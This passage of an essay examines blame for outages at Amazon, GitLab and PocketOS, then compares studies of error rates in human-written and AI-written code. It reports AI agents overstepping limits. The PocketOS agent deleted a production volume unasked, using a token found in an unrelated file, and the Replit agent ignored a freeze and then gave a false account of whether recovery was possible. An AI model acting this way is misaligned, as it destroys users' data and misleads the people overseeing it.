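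Amazon did introduce rules, set to last 90 days, that covered all code changes to about 335 systems. These seem to be the "controlled friction" that Treadwell promised for the most important parts of the shop, according to CNBC's account of the documents. Roytburg concluded that AI-assisted changes would now get more scrutiny, which is true, but so would all other code changes to those systems.

Rules for all changes made more sense than rules for AI alone. A requirement limited to AI-assisted work would not have covered the change on 5 March, which did far more damage. It would also have given engineers a reason to hide their use of AI. But a general rule makes it easier for a company to avoid saying whether its AI tools have a problem of their own.

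### Amazon as seller and user of the tools

Blaming the user protects Kiro, which Amazon launched in July 2025 and wants other companies to buy. Potential customers have a reason to hesitate if Kiro deleted a live system because it chose badly, but if an engineer misconfigured a role, they can assume they would configure theirs properly.

Amazon was also pushing its own staff to use Kiro. Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025) described a November memo in which Amazon steered engineers away from rival tools, a few weeks before the Cost Explorer interruption. Treadwell was one of the two people who signed it, according to a copy of the story on LexisNexis. In March he was in the awkward position of having to explain to staff what part AI had played in the shop's outages, though the first version of the briefing note was franker about AI than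 Amazon's public statement.

Amazon had set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, and employees said it tracked their use closely. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that some employees responded by having agents perform pointless tasks to climb an internal leaderboard called Kirorank, which Amazon shut down in May 2026. Amazon said the leaderboard had never been an approved tool. It had also told employees that how much they used AI would not affect their performance reviews, but Fortune (2026) reported that several thought managers were watching anyway, and one described "so much pressure" to use the tools.

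An engineer who lets Kiro repair a system, or who follows Q's advice, is doing roughly what Amazon has asked for. The engineer should still take care, but when managers encourage people to rely on a tool and then treat a failure with it as the user's error, they leave out their own part in it. One anonymous Amazon engineer told Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, that people were relying on AI so heavily that they had stopped reviewing the code. If this is common at Amazon, retraining one careless user will not solve the problem.

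Amazon has since softened its position in a memo to its engineers, published in October 2026 and introduced by Terkowitz (2026) in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*. The memo called measures such as AI use and the number of code changes "deeply flawed" and warned against turning them into targets. It said that engineers whose work does not benefit from AI should explain why, and that managers should treat this as "a finding, not a failing". But it also defended the measures as good indicators of results and warned that teams not adopting AI were falling behind. *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) observed that the memo left open whether managers could use the numbers in formal reviews or promotions. Amazon also kept its target for weekly AI use.

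Quinn concludes from Amazon's public reaction that the company takes credit for AI when things go well and blames humans when they don't. AWS usually reports its failures briefly and owns up to them well. As far as he remembers, it had never before published a post demanding that a newspaper correct its coverage of a routine outage. After two stories about AI, it published two such posts in three weeks. Newspapers rarely dispute the cause of a routine outage, which is a simpler explanation for some of the difference. Still, Amazon defended its tool much more energetically than it defended the engineer.

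Amazon's account may be right even though the company had a motive to give it, and its case is strong on several points. Nobody disputes that the engineer's access was too broad, and with proper access the December interruption, which did little harm, would not have happened in that form. The far larger outage in March came from a change that bypassed the approval process. Amazon's remedies in both cases were sensible and would also catch human mistakes.

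Amazon also avoided Nissenbaum's "computer as scapegoat" excuse. By blaming people, it kept responsibility with those who can change how the company works. Blaming Kiro would have been a worse explanation, because customers would have learned nothing about the missing approval or the faulty role.

The employees had motives too. Some were sceptical of the tools, and Gizmodo reported that engineers would have preferred Claude to Kiro. Others had complained to the Financial Times that job cuts were leaving them with more urgent incidents each day, which Amazon disputed. They may be quick to blame an outage on a management decision, but they may also be the only people who know what happened and are willing to describe it.

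### Whether anyone was a scapegoat

The AI was not a scapegoat in the December case, though people did blame it, most obviously in the headline about a bot that took down AWS. On its own, the headline blames Kiro too much, because it omits the permissions and exaggerates the size of the outage. But the article beneath it reports the missing approval, the engineer's broad access and Amazon's defence. If the employees were right about the deletion, Kiro's choice was a necessary cause, and saying so does not overstate its part in the failure. Blaming Kiro also did not clear anyone else. The employees who described its part also blamed the engineers for letting it act without intervention, and their doubts were about management's push to use such tools.

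The same three conditions fit the engineer better. Amazon blamed a user. Its explanation omitted the agent's decision, which was probably necessary for the outage, and so overstated the part played by human error. The omission also spared Amazon an embarrassing question about Kiro, which it sells. If the employees' version of events is right, this was scapegoating, even if the people who wrote the statement believed it. The case appears to have been mild, because Amazon did not name the engineer and nobody has reported a punishment. Whether the engineer was also in a moral crumple zone depends on how much control they had. An engineer who knew about the broad permissions and approved the deletion had plenty, while one who had inherited the role from another team and whom Kiro never prompted for approval had very little.

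In March, the people who blamed AI for the whole series of outages went beyond the evidence, especially about the 5 March outage. That meets the first two conditions, but the third is doubtful. They criticized Amazon for rushing to adopt AI, which did not take the blame off management. Their criticism could have distracted from the job cuts, but the Financial Times discussed both in the same article.

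Amazon's internal account of the 2 March outage named Q as a primary contributor, but in public the company said the cause was unrelated to AI and attributed the mistake to a user. This shifted blame from the tool to the engineer. But Amazon also admitted that its own systems had let the mistake spread too far, so this engineer carried less of the blame than the one in December.

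## The same mistake by a person and by an agent: GitLab in 2017 and PocketOS in 2026

In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts programmers' projects, deleted the company's live database by mistake. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. Both companies had weak safeguards and poor backups. GitLab treated its engineer's mistake as a failure of the company's procedures, while the founder of PocketOS published what he called the agent's "confession". Some of that difference is fair, because the agent did things the engineer did not.

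### GitLab, 31 January 2017

GitLab.com ran on two database servers. The primary handled all the traffic, and the secondary kept an up-to-date copy to take over if the primary failed. According to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), the trouble began at about 19:00 UTC with a surge of activity that staff attributed to spam. Part of the surge came from a program deleting a GitLab employee's account. A troll had reported the employee for abuse, and somebody had accidentally scheduled the account for removal.

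By 23:00 the secondary had fallen too far behind to catch up, so the engineers had to empty its database directory and copy everything from the primary again. One of them emptied the directory and started the copy, but the copying program produced no useful output and seemed to be stuck. It was waiting for the primary to start sending data, which is normal, but neither GitLab's instructions nor the program's documentation made this clear. The engineers changed some settings and tried again. At about 23:30 one of them suspected that the earlier attempts had left files behind, so he went to empty the directory again, but he did it on the primary instead of the secondary.

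The servers' names, db1.cluster.gitlab.com and db2.cluster.gitlab.com, differed by one digit. GitLab reported in its first notice that the engineer realised his mistake after a second or two and stopped the deletion, but only about 4.5 GB of roughly 300 GB remained. InfoQ's *Fatigue, Spam, and Lack of Backups Take down GitLab.com* (2017) lists the engineer's tiredness as one of the causes.

The engineers then looked for a backup:

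- **Daily backups:** There were none. The backup program was for an older version of the database software, so it failed every time it ran. It sent warnings by email, but the mail server rejected them because they lacked the right authentication.
- **Disk snapshots:** GitLab had never switched these on for its database servers, because it assumed that the other backups were enough.
- **The secondary server:** The engineers had already emptied it.
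- **Copies for testing:** These worked, but the latest automatic one was almost 24 hours old.

By luck, the engineer who deleted the database had made an extra copy on a test system about six hours earlier, and GitLab restored the site from that. Copying the data back alone took about 18 hours because the test system used slow, cheap disks. GitLab estimated it had lost 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. Its customers' code survived because GitLab stored it separately.

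The post-mortem does not name the engineer. It contains 13 "why?" questions, and only the first answer is about the mistaken deletion. The later answers cover the missing instructions, the rejected emails, and the admission that nobody was responsible for testing the backups. GitLab's public notes from the night, however, included the engineer's name, which he had added himself. The company said it would remove names in future because other engineers might not be comfortable being named.

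GitLab planned to make it clearer on screen which server an engineer was using, take hourly snapshots, monitor its backups and put someone in charge of them. It decided against blocking dangerous commands because it preferred a system in which people could make mistakes and recover quickly. It also broadcast the recovery live on YouTube, and Increment reports that it decided to do the same for every serious outage.

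The 2017 AWS typo came four weeks later and took down Amazon S3, a storage service that many other AWS services depend on, for about four hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* explains that "an authorized S3 team member using an established playbook" entered one value incorrectly and removed more servers than intended. AWS faulted the tool, which had "allowed too much capacity to be removed too quickly", and added limits to it. After the Kiro incident, however, Amazon blamed a person for what was probably an agent's choice.

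### PocketOS, 24 April 2026

PocketOS kept its data with Railway, a cloud provider. Its agent came from Cursor, a company that makes AI programming tools, and ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April, a Friday. The fullest account is by the founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted on X the next day. He describes these steps:

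1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system, when it ran into a credential that did not match.
2. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, which is a virtual disk on Railway's servers. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. To do so it needed a token, a string of characters that programs use like a password. It found one in a file that had nothing to do with its task.
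4. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains. He did not know that it could also delete volumes.
5. The agent sent Railway a single command. Railway's system asked for no confirmation, and within nine seconds the production volume was gone, apparently along with its backups.

It is unclear why an agent working in staging deleted the production volume. The agent later wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. A commenter on Hacker News concluded that PocketOS had used one volume for both. That would have been a serious mistake in itself, but neither Crane's post nor Railway's account confirms it.

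Commenters also argued about a later post in which Crane said Cursor had been in "plan mode", where the agent is supposed to only read until the user approves its plan. One thought he must be exaggerating, while another said they had seen agents edit files in this mode. If Crane is right, Cursor failed to enforce a limit it advertised, which is worse than a model ignoring an instruction.

On Saturday morning, rental offices had no record of the people who came to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

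### What PocketOS got back

The accounts of the loss conflict mainly because people wrote them at different times. Crane wrote his post more than 30 hours after the deletion. By then he had restored a three-month-old backup, and his customers could work again, but with large gaps in their data. On 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered the rest. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) described the recovery as "apparently in full". Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog, says that the customer has all its data back.

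PocketOS was therefore without about three months of data for a weekend. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, instead describes a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. The 30-hour figure probably comes from Crane's post, which he wrote 30 hours after the deletion.

Crane's and Abdelwahab's accounts of the backups also conflict. Crane believed the agent had deleted them, and quoted Railway's documentation, which warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab says the command made them look unavailable on the customer's screen, and that Railway also keeps copies at another site in case of disaster. He does not say which of these Railway used for the recovery. Crane's claim was too strong, but he had good reason to make it, because after more than 30 hours Railway still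 could not tell him whether it could recover anything. That delay caused some of the weekend's disruption.

### Who blamed whom

Crane called the deletion "a Cursor failure, a Railway failure, and a backup-architecture failure". He quoted Cursor's claim that its "Destructive Guardrails" can stop commands that would damage production, and he listed earlier cases of Cursor's agents ignoring instructions. He considered Railway's failures arguably worse, because one command could delete a volume and its backups, and a token made for web domains could authorize that command. He left the model's responsibility for a later post, but stressed that he had used Anthropic's flagship, so nobody could tell him he should have paid for a better model.

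Crane did not criticise PocketOS. The Hacker News user jeremyccrane, apparently Crane, wrote that the company had followed Cursor's rules, thought it had protected its keys, and trusted the backups of a widely used provider. Trusting those backups was a poor decision for a company whose customers cannot operate without its data. A daily copy stored elsewhere would have limited the loss to about a day of data, whether a person or an agent had deleted the volume.

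Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, at first replied to Crane that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". He later blamed a "rogue customer AI" that had used a legacy endpoint, an old way of sending commands to Railway, and he acknowledged a lapse in customer support. With that phrase, he placed responsibility for the AI on the customer, as Abdelwahab did in the title of his post. But Abdelwahab concedes that customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, while a program that sent the same command deleted the volume immediately. He disputes Crane's claim that every Railway token has full powers, since narrower ones existed, but he admits that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required, which was Crane's practical complaint.

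Most of the Hacker News commenters blamed Crane. One put the blame "entirely on the author", and another had read to the end looking for the part where he took any responsibility. They were right about the backups but less fair about the agent's access. Several wrote as if Crane had handed an AI the power to destroy production, and the Freedom of the Press Foundation also attributes the loss partly to a decision to give the agent access. Crane says that nobody made that decision and that he had left a token in a file without knowing what it could do. This was careless, but Railway had made the mistake easy.

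A few commenters took his side. One argued that Cursor had promised protection and that customers have to trust their suppliers at some point, as they trust Amazon not to lose their files. Others thought Railway should never have let one command delete both the data and the backups.

They also discussed Crane's demand that Railway ask for confirmation before deleting anything. The agent was using an interface meant for programs, with no person to type "DELETE", and several commenters expected that an agent would simply send the confirmation too. Tokens with narrower permissions or a delay would work better. Railway now applies its 48-hour delay on deletions to commands from programs as well. The delay would have saved PocketOS's data, and it will also help people who delete the wrong volume themselves.

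### How far the two deletions are alike

| | GitLab, 2017 | PocketOS, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **The act** | An engineer emptied the database directory on the wrong server | An agent deleted the production volume |
| **Part of the task?** | Yes, but on the other server | No |
| **Permissions** | The engineer's normal access | A token made for web domains, found in an unrelated file |
| **Missing checks** | No clear sign of which server he was on, and poor instructions | No delay or confirmation, and no narrower limit on the token |
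| **Backups** | Daily backups had failed unnoticed, but a six-hour-old copy survived | PocketOS had only a three-month-old copy until Railway recovered the rest |
| **Speed** | Seconds | Nine seconds |
| **Named in public** | Nobody in the post-mortem | Cursor, Claude and Railway by Crane, and Crane by his critics |
| **What changed** | Clearer screens, hourly snapshots, monitored backups | A 48-hour delay on all deletions, and a review of how customers create tokens |

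The headlines reported that the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. GitLab's engineer destroyed a database about as quickly, because a computer deletes files at the same speed whoever gives the command.

The events before the deletion matter more. GitLab's engineer needed to empty a database directory to do his job, and he used access that came with the job. Nobody had told the agent to delete anything, and it used a token that it had not been given for its task. An employee who did what the agent did would face harder questions than GitLab's engineer, even in the "just culture" that Reason recommended. Judging the agent more harshly is therefore not necessarily a double standard.

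On the other hand, programs read credentials from files all the time, and nothing seems to have marked this one as off limits. One Hacker News commenter asked Claude Code to find its own key, and it did so in a couple of minutes. A company should assume that an agent may use any credential it can read. It doesn't usually have to assume this about its engineers, so it has good reason to restrict agents more tightly.

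The agent also had written instructions. One, apparently from PocketOS, was never to guess, and the agent seems to have broken it. Another, apparently from Cursor, was not to run destructive commands in Git, the program that tracks changes to code, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a volume is not a Git command, so the agent broke the spirit of this rule but not its wording. Knowingly breaking a rule is a reason to blame a person, but when a model does it, the main lesson is that written rules do not control the model reliably. Crane and many of his critics agree on this, and he wrote that such rules are "advisory, not enforcing".

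Abdelwahab draws a stronger contrast. He says that a person knows the difference between staging and production, and stops and asks for help after making a mistake, while an agent tends to keep going. GitLab's engineer stopped and the team asked for help, but only after he had confused two servers. Agents sometimes stop too, as one did in September 2026.

### Replit and the 48,000 files

In July 2025 an agent made by Replit, which runs a platform for building software with AI, deleted the production database of a project run by the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it not to change anything. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised publicly, called the deletion unacceptable and promised to separate test databases from production ones. Replit supplied both the agent and the platform, so it could blame only its customer. After the PocketOS deletion, three companies could blame one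 another, and Tom's Hardware noted that it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 of his working files in 103 seconds. According to InternetUA's Ukrainian report *«Я щось зламав»* ("I broke something", 2026), he was repairing software that analyses historical stock-options data. He told the agent to copy the files it needed, fix and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. The first 10 of 11 repair jobs went well. The last involved rebuilding a test environment that contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that point to another location, in this case the live files.

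The agent treated the junctions as ordinary folders, followed them, and deleted about 55,550 files, only about 7,300 of which were meant to be deleted. *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, a French report, adds that the agent had written the faulty clean-up script itself. The deletion also destroyed the stored contents of the project's Git history, so Git could not restore thousands of files that it could still list. The agent then told the developer to stop and read its message because it had broken something.

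This accident resembles GitLab's more than PocketOS's does. Like GitLab's engineer, the agent had to delete some files and deleted the wrong ones. But Reddit's users were less kind to the developer than GitLab was to its engineer. According to a bot's summary of the discussion, they harshly criticised him for ignoring basic good practice. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that they criticised him for having no remote backup. They had a point, since a copy on another machine would have let him recover whatever he had saved to it.

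The technology site TechRadar covered the story twice in three days and criticized a different target each time. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* called it "a terrifying warning about AI agents". Fadilpašić's (2026) *'I broke something'* ran under the line "A classic case of FAFO, Reddit agrees". The slang means that the developer had been reckless and got what he deserved.

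### What an agent's confession is worth

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the data. The agent replied that it had guessed instead of checking, had not read Railway's documentation and had "violated every principle" it was given. Crane presented this reply as "the agent on the record, in writing". Futurism warned that his account was not wholly reliable because it relied heavily on the AI's self-diagnosis.

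A language model writes its answer by continuing the text it has been given. When the agent wrote its confession, that text presumably included the rules, the delete command and a question from an unhappy user. An apology that lists the broken rules is a likely continuation, whatever led the model to send the command. The model may have no record of what produced its decision, apart from any reasoning it wrote down at the time. If Crane had published such reasoning, it would be better evidence than the confession, because the model would have written it before anyone knew the deletion was a mistake, though it might still leave out part of the cause.

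Parts of the confession are still useful because people can check them. The conversation would show whether anyone had asked for a deletion, and the activity log would show whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation. But neither record can confirm that the agent "guessed" the deletion would affect only staging. The confession also treats the rule about Git commands as if it covered volumes, which makes the agent sound more disobedient than it was.

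Willison (2025) quotes a similar explanation from another case, in which Claude Code had deleted most of the files on a user's Mac. Claude found from the log that the delete command ended in "~/", which stands for the user's entire home directory. Anyone can check this in the log, but the log cannot show whether the agent included those characters "accidentally", as Claude also said. The Replit agent's explanation was false. It told Lemkin that he could not restore his database, but he did.

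Some Hacker News commenters thought people were too dismissive of agents' explanations. One said that these explanations match independent analysis more often than chance would predict, but gave no figures. Another pointed out that people also invent reasons for their actions. The neuroscientist Roger Sperry experimented on patients whose brain hemispheres surgeons had disconnected, and they confidently explained choices whose real cause they could not have known. Others replied that these experiments are weak evidence about healthy brains.

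People's explanations can be wrong, but other evidence often supports them. GitLab's engineer believed he was on the secondary server. This fits what he did, because the secondary was the server that needed emptying and he stopped as soon as he noticed the mistake. To get comparable evidence about an agent, one commenter suggested putting it in a copy of the situation with nothing valuable in it, changing whatever it named as the cause, and seeing if it deletes less often. Crane's agent said the cause was its failure to check whether the deletion would be limited to staging. An investigator could run the task many times with that information provided and many times without it. If the agent deleted the volume equally often in both cases, its explanation would probably be wrong.

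### Who was a scapegoat

GitLab did not make anyone a scapegoat. The company said plainly that an engineer had deleted the database, but it spent most of its post-mortem on its own failures.

Some accounts did blame the PocketOS agent too much. The OECD's summary attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision" and leaves out the token and the missing delay. Crane's title does much the same, although his post describes both. Crane also spared PocketOS by passing over the company's own poor backups and misplaced token. But his readers noticed this immediately, and he ended up with more blame than before, so the case does not meet the third condition for scapegoating. Whether or not he meant to shift the blame, he did not succeed, and he blamed Cursor and Railway more than the agent.

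The commenters who put all the blame on Crane were also wrong. They left out the agent's unrequested deletion and Railway's part in it, and they did not hold Cursor responsible for a safeguard it had advertised. Crane was not in a moral crumple zone over the backups, since he could have kept his own. He was closer to one over the token, because Railway had not made clear to him what the token could do.

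The developer who lost 48,000 files was more plausibly a scapegoat. He could not recover the files because he had no backup, but the agent's script deleted them even though he had told the agent to leave them alone. People who said he got what he deserved were blaming him for the deletion as well as the missing backup, which drew some of the criticism away from Anthropic.

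## How often human and AI-written code fails: a study of 37,623 code changes and its rivals

A coding agent gets more than its share of blame if people fault it for mistakes that programmers make just as often. Single cases like GitLab's and PocketOS's cannot show whether this happens. That requires knowing how often people make the same kind of error in comparable work. Several research teams compared agents with people in 2025 and 2026, and their results conflict. AI did better on some measures and worse on others, and the agents differed greatly from one another.

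### Reverts over 90 days

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared five coding agents with human programmers. It used 33,596 pull requests by agents and 4,027 by people, all from December 2024 to July 2025, taken from AIDev, a public collection of GitHub pull requests. For each merged change, Kraishan checked whether anyone reverted (undid) it within 90 days.

| Author | Merged changes | Revert rate | Odds ratio against people (95% interval) |
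|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3,035 | 11.5% | 1 |
| OpenAI Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% | 0.50 (0.44 to 0.57) |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% | 1.31 (1.11 to 1.54) |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% | 1.10 (0.93 to 1.31) |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% | 1.00 (0.79 to 1.25) |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% | 0.90 (0.60 to 1.36) |

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds of a revert were 11.5 to 88.5, or 0.130, for a human change and 14.5 to 85.5, or 0.170, for one of Devin's. Dividing 0.170 by 0.130 gives the odds ratio of 1.31, where 1 would mean no difference. Devin's changes were 1.26 times as likely to be reverted (14.5% against 11.5%), which is slightly lower than the odds ratio. The two figures are close when an event is fairly rare.

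The interval gives the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. Devin's lies entirely above 1, so chance is an unlikely explanation for its higher rate. Claude Code's interval is wide, from 0.60 to 1.36, because Kraishan could follow only 267 of its changes. Its true rate could be well below or well above the human one. Only Codex and Devin differed clearly from people, Codex with a lower rate and Devin with a higher one.

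Kraishan also searched the added code for security smells, patterns that suggest a weakness, such as a password written directly into a program. At least one smell appeared in 2.9% of the agents' changes and 4.6% of people's. Smells are only warning signs, and the search could not show whether an attacker could exploit them. Claude Code had the highest share, 9.5%, but its typical change was 495 lines long, compared with 52 for a person's, so there was far more code that could contain a smell.

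Writing larger changes can also make an agent look better than it is. Kraishan measured later maintenance as the number of subsequent edits to a change's main file per line in the change. The median was 0.5 edits per 100 lines for Claude Code and 5.3 for people, but almost all of that gap comes from dividing by size. A 495-line change with about two and a half later edits scores 0.5, while a 52-line change with nearly three scores 5.3.

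### One rate for all AI code

The overall revert rate for AI-written code depends heavily on which agents in the table are included and how their rates are averaged. Multiplying each agent's rate by its number of changes gives about 1,797 reverts among 23,248 changes, or 7.7%, well below the human rate of 11.5%. Without Codex, there were about 714 reverts among 5,492 changes, or 13.0%, above the human rate. A plain average of the five agents' rates is 11.0%, close to the human rate.

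All three calculations are correct, but their results differ because Codex made 76% of the agents' changes, so the pooled figure mostly describes Codex. A sample with fewer changes from Codex and more from Devin could raise the pooled rate above the human rate, even if each agent's own rate stayed the same.

It is therefore a mistake to treat "AI code" as one category. A company defending its tools could cite this table to say that projects revert AI code less often than human code, and a critic could cite it to say the opposite. Codex's good record is no defence if one of Devin's changes takes down a service, and it would be wrong to hold Devin's poor record against Codex. The human rate is also an average, and programmers presumably differ at least as much as agents do.

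### What the revert rates leave out

Nobody assigned the tasks at random. If people gave Codex small, well-defined jobs and kept the harder ones for themselves, Codex would have few reverts even if it were no better at programming than they were. Kraishan acknowledges this and tried to make the comparison fairer by taking the human changes from 810 projects that also used agents.

However, the agents' changes came from many more than those 810 projects. All five agents together opened 9,750 pull requests there, while the table includes 17,756 changes by Codex alone. At least 45% of Codex's changes must therefore come from projects with no human change in the comparison. If those projects rarely revert changes, the comparison makes Codex look better than it is.

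The method for finding reverts is also rough. For each change, Kraishan looked at later edits to the file it had altered most and flagged those whose descriptions read like a revert. This misses faulty code that a programmer rewrote without describing the edit that way. It may also overcount, because a revert of a different change to the same file would have a similar description.

A revert rate also covers only changes a project accepted. In Kraishan's data, projects merged 83% of Codex's pull requests, 76% of people's and 43% of Copilot's. With a larger human sample, *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found merge rates of 76.8% for agents and 82.8% for people.

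Reviewers lower an agent's revert rate by rejecting its worst changes, so they deserve some of the credit when that rate is low. This doesn't show whether they are stricter with changes labelled as AI-written.

Finally, the data covers only public GitHub projects with more than 100 stars, a measure of popularity, not the private code that most companies run. The agents date from before August 2025, and their makers have since released much stronger models.

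### The same collection, counted by fixes

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, also used AIDev but found a less favourable result for agents. They counted merged changes that needed a fix within 30 days. They first looked for later fixes that touched one of the same files, then checked whether each repaired something the earlier change had introduced. Two of them labelled a sample by hand, and an AI model labelled the rest. When they rechecked a sample of the fixes the model had identified, 90% were correct.

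Over the same months, 3.68% of the agents' changes needed such a fix, compared with 2.34% of people's, a difference of about 13 per 1,000 changes. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' changes, with an interval from 1.10 to 2.39, so the odds could be anywhere from 10% higher to more than double.

Over the agents' full period, 22.9% of their changes had a later fix in the same file, but checking confirmed that only 4.5% had a fix that repaired the change itself. Kraishan's reverts were not checked in a comparable way. That and the longer period may partly explain why those rates are so much higher.

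Codex also did worse on this measure, with the highest rate of fixes (5.5%) of the three agents with more than 700 changes. Devin had 3.7% and Copilot 3.5%. Maintainers may patch Codex's mistakes but revert Devin's, or the projects that use them may differ. Either way, Kraishan's ranking of agents by reverts is not a reliable guide to their quality.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues have the better evidence about agents and people as groups, because they compared the two within the same projects and checked the faults. But they did not control who got which task either. They also counted a fault only if someone repaired it, so a fix can be a sign of diligence. When an agent's change was fixed, the same agent made the fix about 70% of the time. Someone who can ask an agent for a quick repair may open a pull request for a small fault that a busy programmer would leave alone.

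Light review may also explain some of the extra faults. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review. If Owen at the bookshop merges an agent's work without reading it, a fault he would have caught in Marta's code counts against the agent.

### Infrastructure changes up to May 2026

*Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) gives newer figures for infrastructure files, which specify the servers, storage and permissions that a system needs. It covers 349,156 pull requests from January 2025 to May 2026, all of which changed such files.

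They paired 2,645 agent changes with human changes from the same project, choosing the closest in time and preferring a similar size. They looked for wasteful designs, such as oversized servers. Agents introduced at least one such design in 10.4% of changes and people in 10.3%, with no detectable difference between them. The matching is closer than Kraishan's, but an oversized server usually costs money without causing an outage.

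Their data also confirms that agents and people do different work. Agents that identified themselves created new infrastructure in 34.0% of their changes, compared with 21.4% for people, and agents' pull requests were about four times as large as people's.

It also reveals a problem with the human baseline. About a third of the pull requests that seemed to be human came from automated bots, which do routine jobs such as updating software versions. Of the rest, 12.3% contained traces of a coding agent, such as a line crediting Claude Code, and the share was growing. Any agent-written pull requests without such traces still counted as human.

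Undisclosed AI work in the human group makes the two groups look more alike. Suppose people make a certain mistake in 10% of changes and agents in 20%. If agents wrote one in eight of the changes labeled human, the measured human rate would be 11.25%, only slightly above the true rate. If they wrote half, the measured rate would be 15%, and the apparent gap would shrink from ten percentage points to five. Researchers may soon find it difficult to collect a human baseline except from old code.

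### Single functions

Other researchers compare functions, the small blocks of code that make up larger programs. In *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025) took real Python and Java functions from more than 17,000 GitHub projects. They asked three AI models to write their own version of each function from its written description. They then ran static analysis, which scans code for suspicious patterns without running it, on more than 500,000 samples.

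The AI-written versions contained more high-risk security vulnerabilities, while the human-written versions were more complex and had more problems that make code hard to maintain. On average, the models produced about 4,000 fewer defective samples than people did in Python, but about 22,000 more in Java.

In September 2026, the same researchers extended the work in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026), which compared 787,562 pairs of functions and added C, an older language in which programmers manage memory by hand. AI code again had more security findings, and more severe ones, in Python and Java. In C the result reversed, and human code had more high-severity findings, mainly errors in handling memory.

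These comparisons have an advantage over the studies of pull requests, because the person and the model perform the same task. But the model is given only a description and cannot look at the rest of the program or run tests, while the human function comes from a published project, where other people may have reviewed and corrected it for years. On the other hand, the AI functions were only about half as long, and some were probably shorter because they left out checks for unusual cases that the human version included.

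How often AI writes passwords and other secrets into code depends heavily on these conditions. Cotroneo and colleagues found that AI models were more likely than people to do this, but Kraishan found such secrets in 0.9% of agents' changes and 2.2% of people's. A model that must write one function from a description has nowhere else to find a password, whereas an agent working inside a project can see where the project stores its passwords. Reviewers may also have rejected changes that contained secrets.

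The models in these studies were older than today's agents, so Improta and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 tasks. The scanners found defects in about two thirds of its answers and security problems in about one third. The researchers had chosen tasks especially prone to such problems, so these figures don't represent the model's normal error rate.

| What the researchers counted | Who had more |
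|---|---|
| Reverts (Kraishan) | Devin more than people, Codex fewer, the others about the same |
| Confirmed fixes (Takerngsaksiri and colleagues) | Agents |
| Security smells in whole changes (Kraishan) | People |
| Wasteful infrastructure (Barrak and colleagues) | Neither |
| Severe security findings in Python and Java functions (Improta and colleagues) | AI models |
| Severe security findings in C functions (Improta and colleagues) | People |

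The bookshop's clean-up job would look different in each kind of study. A scanner might not flag a function that treats a missing number as zero. A count of reverts would include the job only if Marta undid her change, while a count of fixes would include it if she added the missing check instead. A count of outages would include the lost baskets in either case.

When an agent deletes a live database directly, as at PocketOS, it doesn't open a pull request, so none of these measures covers it. Barrak and colleagues tried to identify infrastructure changes that would destroy stored data, but their hand-checked test sample contained only three such changes, too few for a firm comparison with people.

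### Counts without a human baseline

Many studies of AI errors don't compare them with human errors. For example, *Beyond Bug Fixes* (Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy, 2026) examined 1,210 merged changes in which AI agents had tried to fix a bug. The researchers scanned each project for problems before and after the change. Their figures add up to 190 changes, or 15.7%, that introduced at least one new problem.

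Whether 15.7% is a high rate depends on how often people introduce new problems when they fix bugs. Agents would be worse than people if the human rate were 10%, and better if it were 25%. Cynthia and colleagues say they had no matched human baseline, so their work can't be cited as proof that agents are worse than people.

A single change can also distort a comparison between agents. Cursor accounted for 331 problems in only 40 changes, but 233 of those problems came from one change. When the researchers adjusted for the number of lines each agent had changed, most of the differences between agents disappeared.

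Sometimes there is no human error rate to compare with an AI's. *Between the Commits* (2026) reports on a code base that Claude wrote entirely. Session records showed errors 3.8% of the times Claude generated code, and Claude corrected them before committing the code. Programmers also make and correct mistakes as they type, but normally nobody records them.

Bavota (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Issues*, searched GitHub for changes described as fixing a problem in AI-generated code, and found 914 before removing false matches. The study identified 87 types of problem, partly from conversations and interviews. The search is useful for learning what goes wrong, but it cannot show how often AI is at fault. A programmer may well write "fix bug in AI-generated code", but hardly anyone writes "fix bug in human-written code", so the same search for human errors would find almost nothing. This habit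 could also make AI errors seem more common than they are to people who read these descriptions.

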